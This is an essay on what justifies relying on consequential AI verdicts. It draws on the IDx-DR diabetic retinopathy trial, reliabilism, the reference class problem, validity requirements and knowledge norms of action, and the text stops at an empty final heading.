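# Warrant, Reliability and Proof: What Justifies a Consequential AI Decision

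## What do warrant, reliability and proof obligation mean?

When an AI system's verdict can harm someone's health, liberty or livelihood, the people who rely on it need a justification for doing so. Epistemology, legal theory and software engineering all use the terms "justification", "reliability" and "proof", but not always with the same meanings. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, ask what makes a belief better than a guess. Legal theorists ask how strong the evidence has to be before a court may rule against somebody. Software engineers have methods for proving mathematically that a program meets a written requirement.

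One example is IDx-DR, a program that screens for diabetic retinopathy, the damage diabetes can do to the retina. Treatment works best when doctors find the damage early. Staff in an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's retinas and upload the pictures. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, the doctor then gets one of two results: refer the patient to an eye care professional, or rescreen in 12 months. No clinician has to look at the pictures. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR in April 2018, it became the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine authorized to work on its own. Others have followed. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a newer program on more than 1,200 patients.

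In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) compared IDx-DR's results with the assessments of expert graders, who had wider photographs and a cross-sectional scan of each retina. The researchers could make the full comparison for 819 patients. "Disease" in the table means retinopathy beyond the mild stage, or swelling at the center of the retina.

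| Program's result | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Rescreen in 12 months | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

### Believing, acting and releasing

A doctor who reads "refer" on the screen can ask whether to believe that this patient has the disease and whether to send the patient to a specialist. Someone else had to decide earlier whether the program should be on the market. These are three separate questions, and the same numbers can support different answers to them.

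Of the 238 patients the program would have referred, 173 (73 percent) had the disease. A doctor who believed every such result would be wrong more than one time in four. Referring the patient is still right, because the specialist will examine the eye before anyone treats it. According to the FDA's decision on IDx-DR, which the medical-software firm Innolitics reproduces online, people with diabetes should have an eye examination every year anyway, so a needless referral carries little risk.

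The other result, "Rescreen in 12 months," was right for 556 of 581 patients, about 96 percent, which is much better support for a belief. But acting on it could lead to a worse outcome, since 25 people with the disease would have gone home. The FDA accepted this risk partly because retinopathy progresses slowly and the next screening offers another chance to catch it. The agency also tells doctors to retest immediately or refer the patient if the program gives no result.

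The release decision concerns the program's effect on everyone who will use it, so it draws on facts that have no bearing on any single patient's result. Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of Americans with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining the eye directly caught only 33, 34 or 73 percent of cases by the same grading standard. These facts support putting the program into use, but they do not give the doctor a reason to think that the patient in the chair is healthy. The FDA's test for release was whether "the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks", and the agency found that they did, subject to conditions.

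### Justification and warrant

A belief or action is justified when the reasons for it are good enough to make it permissible, even if it turns out wrong. A doctor who followed the label and sent home one of those 25 patients would have been mistaken, but might well have been justified.

Boyce and Plantinga, in *Proper Functionalism*, define warrant as whatever makes the difference between knowledge and mere true belief. Suppose a receptionist believes that a patient's eyes are healthy because the patient seems cheerful, and they are. The belief is true, but it isn't knowledge because it lacks warrant. The definition deliberately leaves open what warrant consists of. Plantinga's own theory is that a belief has warrant only if it comes from mental faculties that are working properly, but one can use the term without accepting his theory.

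Many writers use "warrant" more loosely, for an entitlement to make a claim. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg speaks of a speaker's "warranting authority" in the debate over when a person may assert something, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* surveys. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) uses "warranted" for any belief that comes from a reliable process, which makes it a synonym for "justified". The strict and loose uses differ when a test result is wrong. A doctor may still be entitled to tell the patient "the test found nothing, come back next year", but nobody can know that an eye is healthy if it isn't. From here on, "warrant" has Plantinga's sense and "justification" covers entitlement. Whether a person needs knowledge, and so warrant, before acting on a claim is a separate dispute.

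### Reasons the believer can give, or a process that works

Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief justified, and the main division is between internalists and externalists. Internalists hold that justification depends only on what lies within the believer's own perspective, which usually means what she could find by reflecting. On this view, two people with the same internal perspective are equally justified. Externalists hold that facts outside that perspective can also matter, especially whether the believer's method actually leads to the truth.

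Suppose two doctors use the same reliable program. One has read the trial and can cite its figures. The other believes what the program displays and has never wondered why anyone should trust it. Both are justified if justification depends on whether the method works, but only the first is if it depends on reasons the believer can give. Now suppose a faulty update corrupts the program overnight and nobody notices. The first doctor has the same reasons she had yesterday, so an internalist will say her beliefs are as justified as before. Many externalists would say she now has an excuse for her beliefs but no justification.

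The best-known argument for internalism is an imaginary case by Laurence BonJour, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* quotes in full. Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant, but he has no evidence that he has this power or that such powers exist. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Most people feel that he isn't justified in believing it. Some externalists reply that he is, and point to cases where the intuition goes the other way. Others say that justification requires both a reliable process and some condition on the believer's own outlook, which Norman may not meet. This combined view is still externalist, and it makes the example a much weaker argument for internalism.

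Externalists have a good argument from memory. People forget where they learned most of what they believe, and it would be odd if those beliefs lost all justification as a result. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, uses this point in setting out reliabilism, the most influential externalist theory. He begins with ways of forming beliefs that everybody thinks are bad, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization. These all often lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. In its simplest form, his theory is that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable belief-forming process.

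More reliable processes give more justification. Someone who believes he has seen a mountain goat is more justified after a good look from 30 yards than after a glimpse from far away. A process doesn't have to be perfectly reliable to justify a belief, so a justified belief can be false. Goldman declines to name a threshold for reliability, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) it must be well above one half. For reasoning and memory, he requires only that they mostly yield truths when they start from truths, since good reasoning can't be expected to make up for false premises.

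Goldman was writing about human minds, and he limited the relevant processes, "with some hesitation", to those inside the believer's nervous system. Defenders of computational reliabilism extend the theory to computers, which needs its own argument because a retina program is outside the believer's nervous system.

### Reliability as a frequency

The reliability of a method is the share of cases of a given kind in which it gives the right result. The set of cases counted is called the reference class, and IDx-DR has a different reliability for each one. It was right for 89 percent of all 819 patients, 87 percent of the patients with the disease, and 73 percent of the patients it would have referred. A doctor deciding how much to trust a "refer" result needs the last figure, which is also the least likely to hold for other groups of patients. It depends on how common the disease is, and the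 trial recruited extra patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to find more cases. If only 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease and the trial's error rates stayed the same, the program would refer about 87 people correctly and about 94 wrongly, so slightly less than half of its referrals would be right.

A class can also be too narrow to be useful. Goldman saw that a process described in enough detail happens only once, so it is either completely reliable or completely unreliable. He thought that ordinary judgment uses broad classes, but he could not give a rule for choosing them.

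Reliability can also refer to either past or future performance. A trial measures past results, but the doctor cares about the next patient. Goldman noted that "reliable" could refer to the actual long-run frequency of true beliefs or to what would happen in other realistic circumstances, and that people mostly assume the two agree. Somebody has to check that assumption when software moves to new clinics and cameras.

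Reliability is also different from consistency, which engineers sometimes call reliability too. In a separate study for the FDA, operators put 24 patients through the whole procedure ten times each, using two cameras. For 23 of them, every usable set of photographs gave the same result. This is reassuring about the cameras and the staff, but a program can give the same wrong result every time.

### True by luck

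High reliability does not guarantee warrant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives a version of an example by Bertrand Russell. Someone looks at a clock that reads noon and correctly believes that it is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Looking at clocks is a reliable way to tell the time, yet the person does not know that it is noon.

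The same thing could happen in screening. Young people often have a shiny membrane over the retina, and Abràmoff and colleagues suspect that the program can mistake the shine for the fatty deposits that accompany swelling. The program's photographs also cover less than half the area that the expert graders saw. Suppose a 30-year-old patient has a shiny membrane, and the only damage lies outside the photographs. The program mistakes the shine for deposits and returns "refer". The result is correct, and by Goldman's standard the doctor is justified in believing it because the program has a good record. But the doctor is right only by luck, because the photographs and the result would have been the same if the outer part of the retina had been healthy.

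A common explanation of such cases is that a person who knows something could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. The clock-watcher would have been wrong a few minutes earlier. The luck does not harm the 30-year-old, since the referral is right whatever the reason for it. But it would matter to an investigator who counted the case as a success and concluded that the program can detect that kind of damage.

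### Proof obligations

Software engineers use a stricter standard, the proof obligation, which is a statement that somebody must prove before a step is allowed. Hoang writes that in Event-B, a method for designing systems through mathematical models, proof obligations "must be proved to show that formal models fulfil their specified properties". Abrial (2011) teaches the method through a traffic system in *Controlling Cars on a Bridge*, and a simplified bridge is enough to show how it works.

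Let n be the number of cars on the bridge and d the most it may hold. The requirement is that n ≤ d at all times. It holds at the start because the bridge is empty. When a car drives on, n becomes n + 1, so the engineer has to prove that if n ≤ d beforehand, then n + 1 ≤ d afterwards. This is false when the bridge is already full, so the proof fails and exposes a flaw in the design. The engineer can fix the flaw by letting a car drive on only when n < d. Since n and d are whole numbers, n < d implies n + 1 ≤ d, so the proof now succeeds. A car driving off only lowers n. The requirement therefore holds after any sequence of cars driving on and off, and the engineer doesn't need to test any of them. The proof covers only the model, so a sensor that miscounts cars could still let too many onto the real bridge.

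An engineer could state and prove some obligations of this sort for a retina program, for instance that the software never returns "rescreen in 12 months" for photographs that failed its quality check. But the engineer could not prove that a patient does not have retinopathy, because nobody has defined the disease in terms of pixels.

A proof obligation is a condition that must be met in advance. The FDA's conditions on IDx-DR also had to be met in advance, though they called for evidence rather than theorems. They included accuracy tests under realistic conditions, a training program for operators, and a protocol for deciding which software changes could affect safety. Accountability comes afterwards and determines who must answer for a mistake. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, reports that the maker of IDx-DR assumes contractual liability in place of the clinicians,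 and describes the arrangement as exceptional. Liability may get an injured patient compensation, and it gives the maker a reason to be careful. But it is at best an indirect reason to believe a particular result, because it shows only that the company agreed to pay for errors and so presumably expects few of them.

"Proof" has different meanings in different fields. In Event-B, it means a derivation in which every step follows from stated assumptions by a fixed rule. In court, it means enough evidence for the type of case. A civil claimant usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, while a criminal prosecutor has to remove reasonable doubt. Here, "proof" means a derivation when the subject is software or mathematics. "Standard of proof" (how strong the evidence must be) and "burden of proof" (which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive) keep their legal meanings,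 even when a regulator makes the decision. In this sense, the FDA held IDx-DR to a standard of proof, which its maker met with a clinical trial.

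## Does a good track record justify believing an opaque system?

A doctor who uses IDx-DR can look up how often it was right in the trial, but she can't follow the steps that lead from four photographs to "refer". Philosophers call such a process epistemically opaque. Paul Humphreys defines a process as opaque to a person if she doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether its result is justified, and as essentially opaque if no human being could know all of that. Someone who understands a computer's circuits can account for every step of a tiny program that prints a greeting, but a climate simulation or a large neural network has far too many steps for anyone to check.

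Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, deny that justification requires checking a system's steps. If it did, nobody would be justified in believing what an opaque system produces. Their theory, computational reliabilism, adapts Goldman's account of justified belief by replacing the mental process with a computer simulation. A belief about a simulation's result is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation.

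Durán and Formanek require the believer to have reasons to think that her method is reliable, which Goldman does not, because otherwise the theory could not explain why scientists put so much work into testing their simulations. A researcher who trusts a checking procedure has to be able to say why. Her reasons will rest on other methods, which need reasons too, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

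### Indicators of reliability

Durán and Formanek name four sources of reasons to believe an opaque system, all outside the algorithm itself. Researchers can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that the results match measurements. They can build several different models of the same thing and see whether they agree, as one team did with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. They can look at how well similar methods have worked in the past. They can also draw on experts, though Durán and Formanek consider expert opinion weak support by itself.

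Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the indicators into three kinds:

- **Technical performance** covers accuracy, error rates, the handling of data and tests on unfamiliar cases. Failures count against a system. Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients overdoses after its makers failed to test the software properly.
- **Scientific practice** covers the system's links to what a field already knows, including whether people with expertise in that field helped to build it.
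- **Social assessment** covers debate, replication and acceptance by other researchers. When a team used a search system called BenevolentAI to pick out the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19, other doctors warned that it could weaken some patients' defenses against other viruses. The team accepted that limit.

Durán treats an algorithm's reliability as a propensity to give mostly true results over a suitable range of cases. A track record is evidence of that propensity, but it can mislead if the past cases were unusual. Durán thinks good technical performance is necessary but never enough. He doesn't say how much weight each indicator should get, so two people could agree on all the evidence about a system and still disagree about whether to believe it.

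### A program that labels faces

Durán's main example is a neural network that labels people as criminals from their faces. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained it on more than 1,850 ID photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. Wu and Zhang reported an area under the curve of 0.954, which means the network had a 95.4 percent chance of giving a randomly chosen "criminal" photograph a higher score than a randomly chosen "non-criminal" one. Durán mistakenly takes the figure to mean that the network classified about 95 percent of the faces correctly. The number of people it labels wrongly depends on the cutoff score and on how many of the people are criminals.

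Wu and Zhang also retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48 percent, about the same as guessing. This suggests that the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs, though it doesn't show what the difference was.

Durán concludes that the network is unreliable and that nobody is justified in believing its classifications. It has good technical scores but no connection to research on crime. Whether someone counts as a criminal also depends on laws and social circumstances that a photograph doesn't show.

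Durán's conclusion is plausible, but it fits awkwardly with his own definition. If a reliable algorithm is one whose results are mostly true, a network that labeled 95 percent of new faces correctly would be reliable even if criminologists had no part in it. A better reason to reject the network is that nobody has shown it can label new faces that accurately. Wu and Zhang tested it on one collection of photographs, in which about 40 percent of the people were convicted or wanted. Durán doubts it would be as accurate on a larger and more varied set. On this reading, the second and third kinds of indicator matter because they are evidence of how a system will perform on new cases. A system that relies on causes scientists understand is more likely to keep working when the pictures change.

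### One error rate, two populations

IDx-DR does well on all three kinds of indicator. It has separate detectors for bleeding, fatty deposits and tiny bulges in blood vessels, which doctors already knew as signs of retinopathy. The researchers locked the software before the trial began and set the pass marks in advance, after discussing them with the FDA. Abràmoff and colleagues report that the program flagged 87.2 percent of patients with the disease and cleared 90.7 percent of those without it, after a statistical adjustment for how the trial had recruited people, against pass marks of 85 and 82.5 percent. An almost identical program had caught 97 percent of cases in a laboratory test, which would have led a doctor to expect too much of IDx-DR in the trial. The graders in the laboratory test judged the same pictures as the program, while those in the trial had better pictures than the program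 did.

Suppose the doctor knows all this and the screen displays "refer". The chance that the patient has the disease still depends on its prevalence, the share of patients in her clinic who have it. If the prevalence is p, the program correctly flags 0.872 × p of all patients. It wrongly flags 9.3 percent of the rest, which is 0.093 × (1 − p). The chance that a flagged patient has the disease is therefore

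0.872p / (0.872p + 0.093(1 − p)).

Of the 500 trial patients whom the researchers had not recruited specially to find more cases, 97 had the disease, a prevalence of 19.4 percent. The table compares a clinic with that prevalence to an imaginary one where only 5 percent of patients have the disease, perhaps because most are young and recently diagnosed.

| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 19.4% | Prevalence 5% |
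|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 169 | 44 |
| Wrongly flagged | 75 | 88 |
| Chance that a flagged patient has the disease | 69% | 33% |
| Correctly cleared | 731 | 862 |
| Wrongly cleared | 25 | 6 |
| Chance that a cleared patient is free of it | 97% | 99% |

The program has the same error rates in both clinics, so "refer" multiplies the odds of disease by 0.872 / 0.093, or about 9.4, in each. But the odds start at roughly 1 to 4 in the first clinic and 1 to 19 in the second, so they rise to about 9 to 4 and 1 to 2. The first doctor has fairly good support for believing that a flagged patient is ill. The second would be wrong about two times out of three if she believed it, though she might still be right to refer the patient. To decide what to believe about a patient, a doctor needs to know how common the disease is in the clinic's population as well as the program's track record.

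The table also assumes that the program works equally well everywhere, which may not be true. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 875 patients in a German diabetes hospital. Only 63 percent got a result. Staff could not photograph 92 patients, and the software rejected the pictures of another 228. In the American trial, 96 percent of the patients whom the experts could grade got a result, but staff there could retake poor pictures and use eye drops to widen the pupils, neither of which the German researchers allowed.

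When the German program gave a result, it rated the disease as more severe than an eye doctor did in 41 percent of patients and as less severe in 4.8 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable with the American ones, because the German version sorted patients into four grades. Rating a healthy eye as mildly diseased counted as an error in Germany but would not have led to a referral in the American trial. The gap in usable pictures is harder to explain. The patients who got a result were 46 years old on average, while those whose pictures the software rejected averaged 61, so a success rate that counts only the results leaves out many of the older patients.

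### Which cases should count?

The reference class problem is that one case belongs to many classes, each with its own success rate, and nothing about the case determines which one is right. A 45-year-old with type 1 diabetes belongs to the class of everyone in the trial, but also to the class of patients under 65, whom the program wrongly flagged more often than it did older people. She also belongs to the class of patients at her clinic and the class of patients photographed by the same camera operator.

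The members of the narrowest class are most like the patient, but narrow classes contain few cases. Scans showed swelling at the center of the retina in 19 of the trial's patients, and the program flagged 16 of them, or 84 percent. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 97 percent. A doctor without a scanner also can't use this class, because she can't tell whether her patient belongs to it.

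Philosophers have looked for a rule for choosing the class of cases in which to measure reliability. James Beebe proposed a statistical rule, which is roughly to use the broadest class that no further relevant fact would divide into parts with different success rates. Dutant and Olsson argue that this rule either gives no definite answer or makes reliability the same thing as truth. The second could happen if some combination of facts separates the program's correct results from its errors, because the rule would keep dividing until each class contained only correct results or only errors. Every correct result would then count as perfectly reliable and every error as completely unreliable, so reliability would no longer help anyone judge a result whose truth is still unknown.

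AI makes it harder to choose the range of cases over which to measure reliability, because a system can be reliable on the inputs it usually gets and unreliable over all possible inputs. *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* uses such systems to argue against counting every possible case. That seems right for IDx-DR, since a doctor would learn nothing from its failures on pictures of cats. But somebody still has to decide which cases to count. A doctor can use the narrowest class of cases that she can recognize beforehand and that has enough data. This is sensible, but it makes her justification depend partly on what other people have chosen to measure.

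A system can help by indicating when a case falls outside its range. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) points out that a source may be reliable on average and still fail to recognize the limits of its reliability in a particular case. It argues that people are justified in relying on generative AI only if, among other things, it makes those limits visible. IDx-DR does this to a small extent when it rejects poor photographs. Users of a chatbot that answers every question in the same confident tone have to find its limits themselves.

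### Users and stakes

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object that Durán and Formanek assess the wrong process. A computer's output becomes a belief only when somebody reads and interprets it, so that step must be reliable too. Schmidt and Blatt work with KIARA, a project developing robots for emergencies such as dirty bombs. If the robot's screen displays "door, 100%", a new operator may be certain there is a door, while a developer who knows the software's weaknesses will be more careful. The robot also maps radiation, but its designers made the map for radiation from solid objects. A police officer who doesn't know this could misread the map in a contaminated laboratory.

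The German retina study gives this objection some support at the stage where people take the pictures. The software rejected 46.9 percent of one medical student's pictures on the first day, none on the fourth, and 18.8 percent after a break of 196 days. Computational reliabilists can accept the objection without giving up their theory. Durán has since written that the process includes the setting in which people design, use and maintain an algorithm, although Schmidt and Blatt complain that he doesn't work out the consequences. One consequence is that a trial with trained operators supports beliefs only where the operators have similar training.

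Their second objection is that the threshold for reliability should rise with the moral stakes, so a success rate good enough for a harmless task may be too low for a radiation map. One could reply that the stakes should affect only what people do. A commander can be equally confident in two maps and still demand another measurement before using one of them to send a crew into danger. Philosophers disagree about whether high stakes change what a person knows or only how she should act.

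Humphreys raises a related worry. He thinks an outrageous mistake should lower our opinion of an algorithm's reliability, however rarely it happens. Durán (2025) disputes this claim in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*. Counting serious cases separately removes part of the worry. IDx-DR flagged 173 of 198 patients with the disease, but 37 of the 38 whose sight was in danger. The overall figure understates how well it did at its most important job, and for another system an overall figure could hide a weakness.

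Most users can't do this kind of assessment themselves. Schmidt and Blatt therefore want certifiers, institutions that test systems and their users against recognized standards. A certifier would need a list of the system's main parts, the important design choices and the problems its developers expect. So computational reliabilism still requires some transparency. The doctor can rely on the system without seeing its inner workings only if someone she has reason to trust has seen at least part of them.

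### Who answers for the output?

When a colleague tells a doctor that a patient has retinopathy, he vouches for the claim. She can ask him for reasons and blame him if he was careless. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine can't vouch for its output. They start from Robert Brandom's view that asserting something is an act in which the speaker takes on a duty to defend the claim. Only someone others can hold responsible can take on such a duty, and most philosophers agree that machines can't be morally responsible. If they are right, machines can't assert anything, and their outputs aren't testimony. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that an output gives nobody a reason to believe or do anything until a human vouches for it.

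Brandom describes a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. The parrot doesn't know that red things are colored, or that they aren't green, so it isn't making a claim. Yet Brandom accepts that a listener may infer that something red is nearby, because the squawk and the color reliably go together.

This concession helps the reliabilist. People learn from thermometers without thinking that thermometers testify, and a doctor can likewise treat "refer" as an instrument reading. Sparrow and Flenady reply that somebody has always already vouched for the instrument, which we overlook because it is so common. They also allow that this person may not need to understand how the machine works. It may be enough that someone with a record of good judgment has watched it perform reliably over time. That is very close to what Durán and Formanek ask for.

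The rest of the objection is mostly about responsibility. A doctor who defends a wrong diagnosis with "the machine said so" is offering an excuse. To justify the diagnosis, she has to explain why she relied on the machine. There may also be nobody who can vouch for it, and Sparrow and Flenady warn against blaming a person for claims she never made and could not check. Smart and colleagues reach a similar position starting from reliabilism. They accept that reliability can justify believing an opaque system, but not using it to make morally serious decisions about people, who must be able to challenge the result and hold someone to account.

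### Is it measuring the right thing?

People may use a system with an excellent record at one task to support a claim about something else. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of an employer whose software predicts how long job applicants would stay. The software has predicted well for past employees, but managers read a low score as a sign of poor diligence, and the employer wants to reject low scorers automatically. This example involves three kinds of validity.

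An output has construct validity if it measures what people take it to measure. How long employees stay depends on their working conditions and on what other jobs they can get, so an accurate forecast of it does not measure diligence. Retinopathy is an easier case because doctors define it partly by signs visible in the eye, but the measurement can still be imperfect. Expert graders using photographs alone found swelling at the center of the retina in only 6 of the 19 trial patients whose scans showed it.

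Internal validity concerns whether the evidence supports the relationship that people claim to have found within the group studied. Suppose graduates of famous universities get better ratings at work. Perhaps they are more diligent, or perhaps managers give them better assignments. Mukundan and colleagues use a standard formula to show what happens when an analysis leaves out a cause. If an outcome depends on X₁ with a true slope of β₁ and on X₂ with a slope of β₂, an analysis of X₁ alone gives the slope

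b₁ = β₁ + β₂ × Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁).

The last fraction is the amount by which X₂ tends to rise when X₁ rises by one unit. For example, X₁ could be a student's test score, X₂ the quality of her school, and the outcome her later grade at university. If β₁ is 1, β₂ is 2 and the fraction is 0.5, the analysis gives a slope of 2. Half of the apparent effect of the student's ability, as the test measures it, comes from her school. The score may still predict grades well, but it would be a mistake to read a low score as a limited capacity to learn.

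External validity concerns whether the evidence applies to the people and conditions the system will be used for. The employer has data only on people it hired under its old procedure. The applicants it rejected may be different, and nobody knows how long they would have stayed. The same question arose when IDx-DR moved from American doctors' offices to a German hospital.

More data won't necessarily help, because some claims are non-identifiable, meaning that the observations fit several incompatible explanations equally well. Let o stand for everything in the employer's records, with distribution p(o), and z for diligence, which the records don't contain. A theory about diligence adds q(z | o), the probability of each level of diligence given a record, so the joint distribution is p(o) × q(z | o). Summing this over all levels of diligence always gives back p(o), because the probabilities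 in q sum to 1, so every such theory fits the records perfectly.

Suppose 40 out of 100 employees with similar records leave within a year. The 40 may all have been lazy, or all hard workers who found better pay. A million more records of the same kind would improve the forecast of who leaves but would not show which explanation is true.

This argument doesn't rule out the well-supported claims that scientists often make about hidden things. Mukundan and colleagues say that the support for such claims must come from defensible assumptions or from a different kind of evidence, such as a better measurement. A decision also doesn't always require a single explanation, because the uncertainty doesn't matter if the same action would be right under every explanation that remains plausible.

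A reliabilist can accept all this by specifying which judgments the track record covers. The hiring software has a known success rate for predicting who will stay, but not for judging diligence, because nobody has ever checked those judgments.

### The Validity Case

Mukundan and colleagues propose that an institution should have to write a Validity Case for each claim that it uses to justify an important decision about people. It would state the claim, explain why the data measure it, and deal with other explanations. It would also show that the evidence applies to the people affected, set limits on use, name who must answer challenges, and list the changes that would require a new assessment. The software's maker would supply evidence of what it can do, and the institution using it would have to show that this evidence holds locally. An assessor would then reach one of four findings:

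| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning or measure | Reword or withdraw it |
| The claim is meaningful but the evidence is too weak | Get more evidence, narrow the use, or don't rely on it |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow only that use, and monitor it |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | Suspend the use and reconsider past decisions |

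The employer would have to stop describing low scorers as lacking diligence, including in its explanations to applicants and its guidance to managers. It could not reject people automatically until it had evidence about applicants in general and about whether the policy improves hiring. A trial of the policy or a comparison with a test of the work itself might provide some of that evidence. Going back to human judgment would not remove the requirement, because interviews and work samples would need validating too.

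Nobody has yet shown that Validity Cases would improve decisions. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge this and want studies of whether different assessors would reach consistent findings and whether people could get bad decisions corrected. An obvious danger is that institutions would fill in the form and carry on as before. There is also no universal pass mark, so the assessor would have to decide how much evidence is enough, given how severe the errors could be, whether anyone could reverse them, and what the alternatives are.

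## Must a premise be known before it is acted on?

In a clinic where retinopathy is rare, most "refer" results from IDx-DR are wrong. The doctor should still act on them, even though she doesn't know that her patient has the disease. Other decisions seem to require more. A surgeon who removes a kidney because it is probably the diseased one has acted badly even if she is right. Some philosophers explain the difference with a knowledge norm of action, under which a person may treat a claim as a reason for acting only if she knows it. Others think only the claim's probability and the size of the possible gains and losses matter.

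### The knowledge norm

Hawthorne and Stanley, in *Knowledge and Action* (2008), start from how people criticize each other. Hannah follows a hunch about where a restaurant is and leads her friend Sarah down the wrong street. Sarah would naturally complain that Hannah didn't know the restaurant was there. In another example, a head chef tells an assistant to take a cake out of the oven if it is done. An assistant who takes it out without knowing whether it is done looks incompetent, even if the cake is perfect.

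In a more serious case, a doctor uses a needle without knowing that it is safe, and it turns out to be clean. Hawthorne and Stanley hold that he was still negligent, however confident he felt, unless he has an excuse. People may excuse him if he could not have been expected to realize that he didn't know, perhaps because the supplier had mislabeled the box, but they won't if he was aware that he didn't know.

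Hawthorne and Stanley's other main example is a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a prize of $5,000. You hold a ticket, and someone offers you a cent for it. You reason that the ticket will lose, so you will get nothing if you keep it and a cent if you sell it, and therefore you ought to sell. This reasoning is absurd, even though the premise that the ticket will lose has a 99.99 percent chance of being true. They explain the absurdity by saying that you don't know the ticket will lose. It is puzzling that such a high probability falls short of knowledge, and the same puzzle arises in court when the evidence is statistical.

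Their principle applies to choices where the best option depends on whether some claim p is true. In such a choice, it is appropriate to treat p as a reason for acting if and only if one knows p.

The principle applies to reasons for acting, and a person can do the right thing for a bad reason. If someone offers you $5 for a ticket that is worth $2 on average, you should sell it, but your reason shouldn't be that it will lose. Similarly, a doctor may be right to perform a risky operation but wrong to reason that the patient won't die. The reason matters even when the outcome is the same, because someone who sells the ticket for $5 on the premise that it will lose has the same reason to sell it for one cent.

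### The expected-value view

Knowledge has no role in the standard theory of rational choice. An agent lists the possible outcomes of each option, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total.

For a simple choice, this gives a threshold. Let q be the probability that p is true. Compared with the best alternative, acting gains B if p is true and loses L if p is false. The expected gain from acting is qB − (1 − q)L, which is positive when qB > (1 − q)L. Adding qL to both sides gives q(L + B) > L, so the agent should act when

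q > L / (L + B).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to B. If a mistake would be 19 times as bad as a success would be good, the threshold is 19/20, or 95 percent. The table applies the formula to the lottery and to a flagged patient in the clinic where 5 percent of patients have retinopathy. For the patient, catching a case is assumed to do 20 times as much good as a needless referral does harm.

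| Action | Claim (p) | B | L | Threshold | Probability of p | Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the ticket for 1 cent | It will lose | $0.01 | $4,999.99 | 99.9998% | 99.99% | No |
| Sell the ticket for $5 | It will lose | $5 | $4,995 | 99.9% | 99.99% | Yes |
| Refer the flagged patient | She has the disease | 20 | 1 | 4.8% | 33% | Yes |

The formula gives sensible answers in all three rows and in the needle case, though it has no term for knowledge. If the doctor could fetch a sterile needle in a minute, using the doubtful one gains almost nothing and risks an infection, so the threshold is extremely high. The best alternative to acting may also be to wait and find out more, which has its own disadvantages.

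### Choosing a threshold is a value judgment

The judgment that catching a case is worth 20 needless referrals does not come from the IDx-DR trial. Two doctors can agree on every fact about the program's accuracy and still choose different ratios. A doctor who thinks catching a case is worth 50 needless referrals would refer any patient whose chance of having the disease is above 1/51, or about 2 percent. In the clinic where 19.4 percent of patients have the disease, a patient whom the program clears still has a 3.3 percent chance of having it. A doctor using a ratio of 20 should send her home, but one using a ratio of 50 should refer her. At a ratio of 50, every patient there would be referred, so there would be no point in running the program.

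Philosophers of science discuss this problem as inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgments, because evidence never establishes a hypothesis completely. A scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than we do that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

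Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists could report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. But Rudner argued that settling on a probability already means accepting a hypothesis, namely that the probability has that value. In 2000 Heather Douglas argued that value judgments enter even earlier. Her example was a set of studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, in which pathologists disagreed about what some of the liver slides showed. Counting the doubtful slides as cancer makes a false alarm more likely, while leaving them out makes it easier to miss a real danger. Someone has to choose how to count them before there is any probability to report.

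A doctor who uses IDx-DR also can't apply Jeffrey's division of labor, because the screen shows "refer" or "rescreen in 12 months" and no probability. The program's designers have already decided how to weigh missed cases against false alarms. A doctor with different priorities, or a patient who is unusually worried about her sight, can't see what threshold they chose.

### Can high stakes take knowledge away?

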